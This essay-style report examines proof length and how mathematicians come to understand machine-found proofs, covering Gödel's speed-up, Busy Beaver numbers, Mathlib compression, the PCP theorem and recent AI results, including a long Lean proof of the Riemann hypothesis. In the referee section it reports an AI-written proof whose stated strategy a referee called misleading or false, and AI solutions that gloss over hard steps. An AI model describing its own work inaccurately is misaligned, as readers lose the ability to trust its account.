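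### A theorem about its own proof

In a short note of 1936, Gödel observed that moving to a stronger theory can shorten some proofs enormously. The following sentence, G, shows how:

> This sentence has no proof in T shorter than a million symbols.

T can express G because Gödel found a way to encode formulas and proofs as numbers. Assume T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

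Suppose G had a proof in T with fewer than a million symbols. Then G would be false, and T could prove this by writing out the short proof and checking it line by line. T would then prove both G and its negation, which is impossible. So G has no proof that short, and therefore G is true.

T can prove G too, but only with a long proof. One such proof checks every string shorter than a million symbols and confirms that none is a proof of G. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10^2,000,000 such strings. Shorter proofs exist. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) considers the closely related statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols. The length of that statement's shortest proof in T grows roughly like some fixed power of m. But because G is true, every proof of G in T has at least a million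 symbols, or about 400 pages.

If T's consistency is an axiom, nobody has to rule out all those strings, because the argument above that G is true assumes only that T is consistent. A formal proof can still take thousands of lines, since it has to spell out how T encodes and checks proofs, so the saving may be modest when the limit is a million symbols. But if the limit in G is raised to 10¹⁰⁰, every proof in T has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe, while the proof that uses the axiom gains only a few symbols. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that once a theory can prove consistency in general, its proof of consistency up to a particular length grows only with the number of digits in that length.

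The extra axiom requires little additional trust, since anyone who trusts T's theorems already believes that T is consistent. Lean users do not need to add it when T is ZFC, because Lean's logic, with its inaccessible cardinals, can prove that ZFC is consistent.

### Why new axioms and concepts shorten proofs

Without the axiom, a proof in T has to deal with a huge number of strings, and the axiom gives one reason that covers them all. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding any axiom A that T cannot prove shortens some proofs by more than any computable amount. Once A is an axiom, the statement "A or S" has a proof of a line or two for every statement S. If there were a computable bound on the length of T's own shortest proofs of such statements, a program could decide whether T proves "A or S" by trying every string up to that length. But T proves "A or S" exactly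 when T with the axiom "not A" proves S, and no program can decide this for every S.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of this theorem. The theorems whose proofs become shorter in the argument are contrived, since nobody who accepts A would bother to prove "A or S". Stronger axioms also do not always shorten proofs much. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* compares several systems of arithmetic and finds that allowing more kinds of proof by induction shortens some proofs super-exponentially, but that some systems that also add sets of numbers shorten proofs little further.

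A new axiom can also provide a proof where there was none. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives the example of Goodstein's theorem. Writing 4 as 2², replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next terms are 60 and 83, and the sequence keeps growing for an immense number of steps, yet Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. His proof uses infinite sets, and the theorem cannot be proved from the usual axioms for whole numbers alone.

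A new concept doesn't let people prove anything new, because they can always replace the word with its definition, but it can still save a great deal of work. If 101 pigeons sit in 100 holes, some hole contains at least two. A SAT solver receives this as about half a million clauses, such as "pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in hole 1". In 1985 Armin Haken showed that proofs of this fact by resolution grow exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution, the rule behind the clause learning used in SAT solvers, has no way to count, whereas a person can prove the fact by counting the pigeons. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) cites a 1987 result of Samuel Buss that textbook logic has exponentially shorter proofs than resolution.

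The length of a machine's proof may therefore depend mostly on the language it is written in. This leaves some hope for a shorter proof of the result about Schur's problem, whose current proof has 11 trillion clauses, although nobody has found the concept that would provide one.

### Busy Beaver numbers

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of squares that each contain 0 or 1, and a small number of states. At each step, its current state and the symbol on the current square determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of zeros.

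*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives BB(2) = 6, BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870 and checked the proof in Rocq. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), this required analysing 181,385,789 machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts covering two machines, and that the rest was complete by 25 July.

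If a program could calculate BB(n), anyone could settle whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. No program can settle this for every machine, and BB(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can calculate. The rules of a six-state machine fit on one line, but the obvious proof that it halts is a list of the steps it takes, which can be extremely long. Write 10↑↑k for a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑2 is 10¹⁰. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that the record holder takes more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps. Yet the contributor mxdys proved in June 2025 that it halts, using an argument that skips nearly all of the run, so the obvious proof can be far longer than the shortest one.

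Nobody knows the value of BB(6), partly because nobody can prove whether a machine called Antihydra ever halts. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, more than two-thirds of the numbers so far are odd. If odd and even numbers turn up about as randomly as coin tosses, it will almost certainly never halt.

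For large enough n, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) if it is consistent. One can build a machine that searches all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If this machine has n states, proving the value of BB(n) in ZF would require proving that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory like ZF cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom of choice does not change this result.

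*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle, with 7,910 states. It tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman and relies on a result for which he has published no proof. Later machines search directly for a contradiction in set theory. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* put the record at 432 states in August 2025 and 215 on 21 October 2026, after four people improved it within ten days, some with help from ChatGPT. ZF can settle BB(5) but not BB(215), and nobody knows where in between it first fails. Aaronson conjectures in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that set theory already fails at BB(20). In November 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) shared news of a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. This does not lower the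 record for ZF, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

Some famous conjectures are also statements that a particular machine never halts. One machine with 25 states tests the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds an exception. Another, with 744 states, does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. ZF cannot prove the value of BB(744), but that does not put every question about a 744-state machine out of reach. Alpöge's theorem implies that the Riemann machine never halts. People deliberately designed the machines whose halting is known to be undecidable in ZF. Antihydra is more worrying because nobody designed it to be hard, but it may still have a short solution that nobody has thought of.

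### Human mathematics as the compressible part

The theorems people care about may be unusual in tending to have short proofs. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which had about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other items. They compared two lengths for each item. The wrapped length is the number of tokens in its source code. The unwrapped length is the number of basic terms left after repeatedly replacing every cited item with its contents. If the first of ten items uses a basic term twice, and each later item cites the one before it twice, all ten are equally short on the page, but the last unwraps to 1,024 basic terms.

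Mathlib follows this pattern. Median wrapped length mostly stays between 50 and 120 tokens, even for items that rest on up to 300 layers of earlier ones, while unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. In the most extreme case, an algebraic geometry proof of about 600 lines unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms.

Aksenov and colleagues then compared Mathlib with simple models in which a proof is a string of symbols and a definition is an abbreviation. If the order of the symbols does not matter, a few abbreviations shorten strings enormously, as decimal notation replaces a million tally marks with seven digits. If the order matters, there are so many strings that a modest number of abbreviations shortens most of them only by a constant factor. Mathlib fits the model in which order does not matter. The researchers conclude that human mathematics is a small, highly compressible part of formal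 mathematics, which contains everything that follows from the axioms.

Michael Freedman worked on both papers, so they are not independent evidence. The one he wrote with Barkeshli and Douglas also includes a rough model of proof search, in which the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each extra step doubles the search time, a machine a billion times faster than a person can find proofs only about 30 steps longer in the same time. Machines would therefore need good definitions as much as people do, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect them to keep to compressible paths. If so, a machine that finds a deep proof has probably found one that is fairly short in some vocabulary, which people could try to learn.

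The measurements support only a weaker claim. Unwrapped length counts a cited theorem again every time it occurs, so 10¹⁰⁴ is not the length of the shortest proof without definitions. One seven-token abbreviation unwraps to 10⁴⁸ terms only because it names something deep. Mathlib also contains only what people have managed to write down, so it would look compressible even if many important theorems had only long proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues accept that people manage to find long proofs partly because the ones they find are the easy ones to find.

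The claim that the rest of formal mathematics resists compression is an assumption. As an example, Aksenov and colleagues believe that proving a typical large collection of clauses has no solution takes exponentially many steps. They base this on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. Strictly, they need a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, because even if P ≠ NP, short proofs could exist that nobody can find quickly.

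The boundary of human mathematics is also unclear. Barkeshli and colleagues place statements about unstructured collections of clauses outside it, but people asked about Schur's numbers and Pythagorean triples for ordinary mathematical reasons, and the only known proofs are gigantic. Aksenov and colleagues consider the possibility that the shortest proof of the Goldbach conjecture has 10¹⁰⁰ lines. They leave open whether it would then belong to human mathematics, although this is the kind of case that would settle the dispute.

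### Checking a long proof in a few places

A person who only wants to know that a long proof is correct may not have to read much of it. In the early 1990s Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and other computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs". It shows how to rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the original is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the stated length, any purported proof fails at least half the time, and the chance of it passing 100 independent rounds is below one in 10³⁰.

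The rewriting spreads every error over the whole text. For example, the lists 3, 1, 4, 1 and 3, 1, 5, 1 differ in one place, so someone who checks one random position notices the difference only a quarter of the time. Each list can instead be treated as the coefficients of a polynomial, 3 + x + 4x² + x³ or 3 + x + 5x² + x³, and replaced by that polynomial's values for x from 1 to 1,000. The polynomials differ by x², so the new lists disagree at every position. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most three agree at no more than three points, so checking one random position exposes a difference at least 99.7% of the time. The full construction is far more elaborate because it has to check logical steps as well as whether copies match.

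A machine would have to produce the new text, which is longer than the original, but by no more than a fixed power of the original's length. The author must also fix the text before learning which places the checker will read. Under these conditions, a patient person could in principle test a proof that nobody could check in full by hand. But each place in the new text mixes information from many parts of the original, so a person who sampled it would become almost certain that the theorem is true without learning anything about why.

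### What this means for the two forecasts

Logic shows that a short theorem need not have a proof of manageable length. Adding axioms does not change this, because the argument about programs also applies to the enlarged theory. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) similarly shows that for every theory there is a second theory whose consistency, checked up to a given length, the first can prove only with proofs whose length outgrows every computable limit. This supports Zeilberger's view that some truths have no proof that a person could read, but the known examples are mostly about proofs and programs, and a number theorist might never need one.

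People might not want a theorem's shortest formal proof, which could be as opaque as the half-page proof of the Robbins conjecture. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav to explain why mathematicians look for new proofs of known theorems. A second proof may connect two fields or introduce a technique that works elsewhere, and it can teach people more than the first even if it is longer.

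The optimists' forecast is also easier to confirm than Zeilberger's. They can show that a particular theorem has a short proof by finding one, while he can only point to theorems that nobody has simplified yet, such as the four-colour theorem. Once a theorem has a proof, a program could in principle find the shortest one by trying every shorter string, but there are 10^2,000 strings of just 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100. Logicians can show that every proof is long for sentences like G, or in weak systems such as resolution, but nobody knows how to do so for an ordinary theorem in a system as strong as ZFC or Lean. No logician can therefore tell whether the four-colour theorem has a proof that a person could check by hand.

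## Whether people have come to understand machine-found proofs

Logicians cannot tell in advance which machine-found proofs people will come to understand, but there are now enough cases to compare. Mathematicians simplified one of these proofs within weeks, but after 50 years of work on another they still need the computer.

### The Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, which sets obey. For sets, let x + y mean everything in x or y, and let n(x) mean everything outside x. Two of the rules let people reorder a sum and move its brackets. The third is

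n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Sets satisfy this because n(x + y) contains whatever is in neither x nor y, and n(x + n(y)) contains whatever is in y but not in x. Together they make up everything outside x, and everything outside that is x. Robbins asked whether any system with these three rules must also obey the other laws of sets, such as n(n(x)) = x.

Alfred Tarski passed the problem on to students and visitors, but none of them solved it. Steve Winker later showed that it would be enough to find two elements c and d with c + d = c. This is easy for sets, since d can be the empty set, but Robbins's rules do not include an empty set. William McCune wrote EQP, a saturation prover for equations, at Argonne National Laboratory. In October 1996 it found the missing step after searching for about eight days.

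People could check the half-page proof by hand, so nobody had to trust the program. But the proof uses expressions such as n(n(x + x + x) + x) without any hint of why anyone would try them. Bernd Dahn published a revision for human readers in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later redrew the argument with a box in place of each n. Both made the steps easier to follow, but probably neither supplied an idea from which someone could rebuild the proof.

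### The four-colour theorem after 50 years

The four-colour theorem has had far more attention than the Robbins conjecture. People have shortened the list of configurations in the four-colour proof, and Gonthier moved the checking into a general proof assistant. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, treats Gonthier's work as the answer to people who asked whether they could trust the program.

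Neither change made the theorem easier to explain. Mathematicians would need an argument that makes the ring colourings unnecessary, and they have not found one. After about ten years, no one has found an easier explanation for the SAT solver results on Pythagorean triples and Schur's problem either, though far fewer people have tried.

### The unit-distance counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10 × 10 grid of points, there are 180 such pairs if the unit is the distance between neighbours, and 288 if it is the length of a knight's move in chess, because a knight can move in eight directions while neighbours lie in only four. Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions, since some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways (65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49). With the unit chosen this way,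 the number of pairs grows a little faster than n, but eventually more slowly than n^1.01 or any other power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nobody had successfully applied these ideas to the problem before. A companion paper by nine mathematicians, released with the announcement, included a streamlined version of the proof. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, called the construction "intimidating". Within weeks others had improved the result substantially.

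According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers also adapted the core of the proof a week later and disproved another major conjecture. This was presumably the sum-product conjecture, which four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, disproved for real numbers with related techniques.

The sum-product conjecture concerns what happens when people add or multiply all pairs from a set of numbers:

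| Set | Different sums | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 15 | 9 |

A set of evenly spaced numbers has few distinct pairwise sums, and a set in which each number is double the last has few distinct pairwise products. Erdős conjectured that no large set can have few of both. Bloom and his colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than Erdős expected. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

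People adapted part of the machine's construction to a different problem, which is good evidence that they understood its proof, because they had to see which part would carry over. The speed is less impressive than it looks. The nine people who wrote the companion paper must have seen the proof before the public did, so outsiders can't tell how long it took them to understand it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

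In July 2026 AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps given by polynomials. One such map sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches small areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that, for complex numbers and any number of variables, whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

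A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a list of polynomials whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and which sends two different points to the same place. A person with a computer algebra program can check one by multiplying out the determinant and substituting the two points, so there is little proof to understand. The check doesn't show where such polynomials come from, or whether this example is isolated or one of a large family, and those questions are harder.

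### Two-thirds of the zeros

The fastest complete case came from number theory. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, Claude proved that at least two-thirds of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line and are simple (of multiplicity 1).

Hugh Montgomery had obtained the same fraction, 2/3, in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. He showed that the multiplicity, averaged over these zeros, is at most 4/3. (A zero of multiplicity 2 counts as two zeros in this average, each with multiplicity 2.) Subtracting each zero's multiplicity from 2 gives 1 for a simple zero and 0 or less for any other, so the average of these differences is at most the share of zeros that are simple. That average is at least 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.

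Anthropic's paper describes how Claude removed Montgomery's assumption of the Riemann hypothesis by using an inequality about matrices instead. A refinement raises the share of zeros to 67.25%. On 2 September, Lamzouri (2026) gave a shorter argument for the same figure in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. He found Claude's proof technically intricate, with a main mechanism that was "not immediately transparent". He replaced all the matrices with a single inequality and could then apply Montgomery's theorem directly, in a form that no longer needs the Riemann hypothesis. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an October preprint by Knausgård that raises the share to 67.35%.

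A specialist found a simpler reason for the result within weeks, and another improved the result soon afterwards. It helped that Claude's proof supplied a missing piece of an argument that number theorists had known for 50 years.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 came as a 166-page manuscript and Lean code. Specialists can read a text of that length, so it was never inaccessible in the way Alpöge's archive was.

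Williams reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution. This was the readable but incomplete proof that Tao ranked above the Riemann proof. Ten weeks is a short time to surpass the solution of such a problem, but this is only weak evidence that people had absorbed OpenAI's proof, because a stronger result need not build on an earlier one.

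De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians had contributed to the September proof. Such a dispute would be unlikely unless experts recognised earlier ideas in the text. If they did, part of the proof was already familiar, and the time it takes to absorb the rest is weak evidence of how people cope with a machine's own ideas.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

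The Riemann proof was a harder test because readers had no paper to start from. They did have several much shorter versions within ten days:

| Date | Version | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's archive | 17,374,215 lines |
| 25 November | The archive after volunteers had merged and pruned its files | 14,583,569 lines |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau's compact rewriting | 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code |
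| 26 November | The Lean community's main version, adapted from Sernau's readable edition | 478,591 lines |
| End of November | Baiying Liu's written proof | About 700 pages |

About two hundred volunteers on GitHub rebuilt the original archive and cut its length by 16%. Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, wrote a new proof of the same five theorems in two editions.

In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) investigated whether deletion alone could have achieved such a length. They traced which of the 871,784 definitions, theorems and other items in the volunteers' version the five main theorems depend on. Deleting the rest would have removed only 2.8% of the items' lines. They then looked for the same items in the community's new version and found only 47 matches among about 26,000. Nine of the matches were the five theorems and their definitions,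 which the rewriters had to keep.

So nearly all of the original archive served the proof, but Sernau's team found a way to do without most of it. The average item is about 13.6 lines long in both versions, so the new one is shorter because it needs fewer statements, about one for every 33 in the old one.

The new version is also better organised. It separates a general library, which other people could use for different theorems, from the material specific to this proof. In the volunteers' version, the main parts all depend on one another.

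Sernau credits both his colleagues and Claude with the rewriting, but has not published how they divided the work. The team shortened the proof more than a hundredfold, which made it more practical for people to understand, but according to the notes that accompany the rewriting, "No mathematician has read it through".

### Explaining the ceiling

The first reading aids appeared almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into 14 components and links 107 items to the Lean code behind them. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft of his guide the day after the release and a 265-page draft the day after that. The longer draft works out the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, but does not prove the ceiling.

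At the end of November, Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) derived the ceiling as well. Liu follows Sernau's arrangement but uses only published mathematics and does not rely on the Lean code. Deriving the ceiling takes roughly 600 pages, plus 60 pages of appendices. The final part then combines the estimates and deduces the hypothesis in about seven pages.

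For example, the arrows (3, 1) and (1, 2) span a parallelogram with area 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. When the arrows have whole-number coordinates, the area is a whole number, so it is at least 1 unless they lie along the same line. It is also at most the product of the arrows' lengths, here √10 × √5, or about 7.1. If somebody proved that this product was below 1 for two such arrows that did not lie along the same line, they would have a contradiction.

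Liu's proof uses automorphic forms instead of arrows, in a space with a great many dimensions. It takes n forms that nearly fill the space and estimates the volume of the box they span. Let m be the number of theta lifts in the chain, and let R be the amount by which the prime sum up to X exceeds its prediction, divided by X and measured in suitable units. Simplified a little, the two estimates are

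log(volume) ≤ n × (A − m × R + error)

log(volume) ≥ n × (A − error)

The first limits the volume by the lengths of the sides, which get shorter the more the primes exceed their prediction. The second comes from the product formula, which generalizes the fact that every nonzero whole number has size at least 1. A is the same in both, so it cancels, and m × R is at most the sum of the two errors.

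This is why Claude's proposal to use about √X lifts mattered so much. Liu takes m to be √X rounded up to a power of 2, so R is at most the errors divided by about √X. Since R is the excess divided by X, the ceiling on the excess is about √X times the errors. The errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of X.

So people can now explain the ceiling in one sentence. If the primes exceeded their prediction by too much, the box would be too small to exist. This resembles Stepanov's argument, in which a polynomial would otherwise have more zeros than its degree allows. Proving the two estimates is much harder, and specialists will have to go through those 600 pages to see whether each has a comparably simple explanation.

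Liu credits OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude with help in drafting, reasoning, checking references and auditing. Given this help, a text of nearly 700 pages that appeared ten days after the release is weak evidence that Liu has absorbed all of it. Other people can still read and criticise it, and Liu already thanks one person for pointing out an error.

Holtz released her paper on 2 December. The sums in these proofs keep only about half of the primes, which introduces a second function whose zeros might cancel those of the zeta function. Holtz uses a known inequality, the quadratic large sieve, to show that some choice of primes avoids the problem. She also restates the estimate she leaves unproved in a form that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Early work on understanding a proof typically proceeds this way, by cleaning up the part that people understand and isolating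 the part they don't.

Axiom and Liu independently released extensions to larger number systems on the same day, 29 November. Both compare volumes as above, but Liu first treats CM fields and derives the result for totally real fields from them, while Axiom works in the opposite direction. That both approaches work suggests that the main idea can be separated from the details of Alpöge's archive.

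For the Riemann hypothesis, the delay may have been about ten days, if it ends when an outside specialist can explain the main idea. By Buzzard's stricter standard, understanding will take much longer. Torres summarises Scott Aaronson's view that distilling the ideas will take years, which would be normal even for a human proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Fukui says it won acceptance through long accounts in which other teams checked his arguments and filled in the details.

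### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the machine produced | What people had afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (1976) | Checks of about 2,000 configurations | A shorter list that still needs a computer | No proof by hand after 50 years |
| Robbins conjecture (1996) | Half a page of equations | Versions rearranged for readers | About 2 years |
| Pythagorean triples (2016) and Schur's problem (2017) | Certificates of 200 terabytes and 2 petabytes | No proof without the computation | About 10 years so far |
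| Unit distances (May 2026) | A construction from algebraic number theory | A streamlined proof, improvements and a new application | A week for the application |
| Jacobian conjecture (July 2026) | A map that breaks the conjecture | A direct check, which does not explain the example | None for the check |
| Two-thirds of the zeros (August 2026) | An intricate proof with matrices | A shorter proof, then a better figure | Weeks |
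| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | 166 pages and Lean code | A stronger solution, with a readable but incomplete account | 10 weeks for the stronger solution |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | 17 million lines of Lean | A 700-page account written with AI | About 10 days |

One might expect people to digest counterexamples and short proofs quickly and long case checks slowly. The table supports the expectation about long case checks, since nobody has replaced any of the three large ones with an argument that a person could go through.

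The evidence supports the first half less well. The Robbins proof was the shortest, but a version written for human readers took about two years to appear, and it is still hard to say why the proof works. The Jacobian counterexample is easy to check, but checking it does not explain why it is true. The Riemann proof was by far the longest text in Lean, yet a written account with a recognisable main idea appeared sooner than the human-readable version of the Robbins proof.

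A better predictor may be whether the machine's proof uses concepts people already have. Number theorists knew Montgomery's argument, and automorphic forms are hard but have textbooks and specialists, so these readers can ask what each part of the proof is for. The substitutions in the Robbins proof and the clauses in a SAT certificate do not belong to any theory that readers could connect them to. This explanation fits the eight rows, but with so few cases it is easy to find one that fits after the fact.

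The dates also make the cases hard to compare fairly. McCune's readers in 1996 had no AI system to rewrite the proof for them, whereas everyone who has worked on the Riemann proof could use several. Problems have also had little time to emerge in the recent cases. If specialists get stuck halfway through Liu's 600 pages, the last row will look much less encouraging in a year.

The most important caveat is that every case in the table is famous. Takamatsu and colleagues note that at least 89 preprints about Alpöge's release appeared within six days, and few theorems will ever attract that much attention. Most of OpenAI's October results have had far less. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists about a dozen people who formalized, extended or used some of them in Lean. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam, for example, took a bound for complex numbers on the number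 of operations needed to multiply matrices and extended it to other number systems. This follow-up work covers only a small part of the release.

Whether people come to understand a less famous result depends on whether someone cares enough to study it. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that he digests, simplifies and generalizes the ideas he gets from language models, and that his final proofs are easier to read than what ChatGPT gave him. But Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, said people also post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that they have not read themselves. He expects that no human will ever read them.

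A fairer test would be to pick 30 of the October results at random and check, a year after their release, whether any specialist can explain each one. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. The fast cases show that people can quickly understand a machine's proof when it is famous and enough of them want to, but they give little idea of how often this happens.

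## Whether machines can explain their proofs to people

Few of the ordinary results AI systems now produce will get the attention the Riemann proof got. This would matter less if the systems could explain their proofs. An explanation has to show which step is the key one and why it works. Lean's kernel cannot check whether an explanation does either, so evidence of how well the systems explain has to come from people who read AI-written proofs or try to learn from them.

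### What referees thought of the writing

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten such problems, each with a human solution of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call language models many times and check the work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. In June 2026 thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them.

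Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The editors rated five of the 39 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. The ratings are a poor measure of readability, because the editors had told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad the writing. The referees' comments are more useful for judging how clear the solutions are.

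A recurring complaint was that the systems explained routine steps, which a specialist can supply without help, in great detail and hurried past the hard ones. One solution justified (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another, on a different problem, covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph about "standard arguments" and cited important books that did not contain what the proof needed. Tao, who had seen these results, made the same complaint in August, in addition to his worry that polished prose hides where the difficulty lies.

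A proof can also be correct without providing the idea that would make sense of it. In one problem, some nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each weight counts only if its own coin, which has probability p of landing heads, lands heads. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total has at least a probability p of reaching p, whatever the weights are. For example, p = 0.4 fails because with three weights of ⅓, at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is 0.352. The harness ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between ⅓ and 1 except ½. It also proved that the inequality holds for ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and for a further family of values that appeared to be new.

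The main tool in ProofCouncil's proof was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, after trivial rescaling. One case of the conjecture is that if eight numbers sum to at least 0, so do at least seven of their 28 pairs. ProofCouncil did not notice the connection, but the human authors did, and it let them use a published theorem to settle every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They considered this observation the main novelty of their solution. A reader of ProofCouncil's proof could check each step without learning that the problem belongs to a theory almost 40 years old.

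A more worrying case is a solution to a computability problem, which the referees accepted as correct. Halfway through, it describes the strategy for the rest of the proof, and one referee called this description "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The proof did not depend on the description, so it was still valid. Lean would have accepted a formal version of the proof even with the same description included as a comment.

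Referees also rated two solutions to a problem about lattices essentially flawless but complained about the writing. One noted that ChatGPT's solution followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". None of the systems drew a figure for two geometrical problems, though mathematicians in those fields would expect one.

The referees thought ChatGPT's solution to the computability problem was "perhaps slightly above average when compared to typical human solutions", apart from its missing citations. They also praised two solutions to a topology problem as close to what a mathematician would write. So current systems can explain some proofs well, but not reliably.

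In the next round, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper on another system, reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. In June, ProofCouncil had skipped six problems and lost another to a technical fault.

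The exposition was "generally weak", and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for it. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, about 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. It got two more correct answers than Astra, and its citations were adequate in seven solutions instead of four. The two rounds used different problems and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show whether the writing improved. But the October results show that a system can solve almost every problem in a set and still explain many of its solutions badly.

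### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from Euclid's

Referees' complaints depend on taste, so a measure that can be counted helps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three AI models to re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model received the statement, Euclid's definitions and axioms, and the earlier propositions. It had to write a proof and list everything it used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues then compared the lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

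Overlap is the number of references two proofs share, divided by the number that appear in either. If Heath cites A, B and C, and the model cites B, C, D and E, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and about 0.37 between Opus and Heath. An AI judge also sorted the proofs by route. Human experts checked a sample of its decisions on Opus's proofs, and Opus redid the few proofs that contained errors.

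| Prover | Same references as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route | References to definitions and axioms | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's Euclid | – | – | – | 13% | 314 words |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 68% | 27% | 40% | 568 words |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 87% | 7% | 40% | 702 words |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 63% | 35% | 47% | 375 words |

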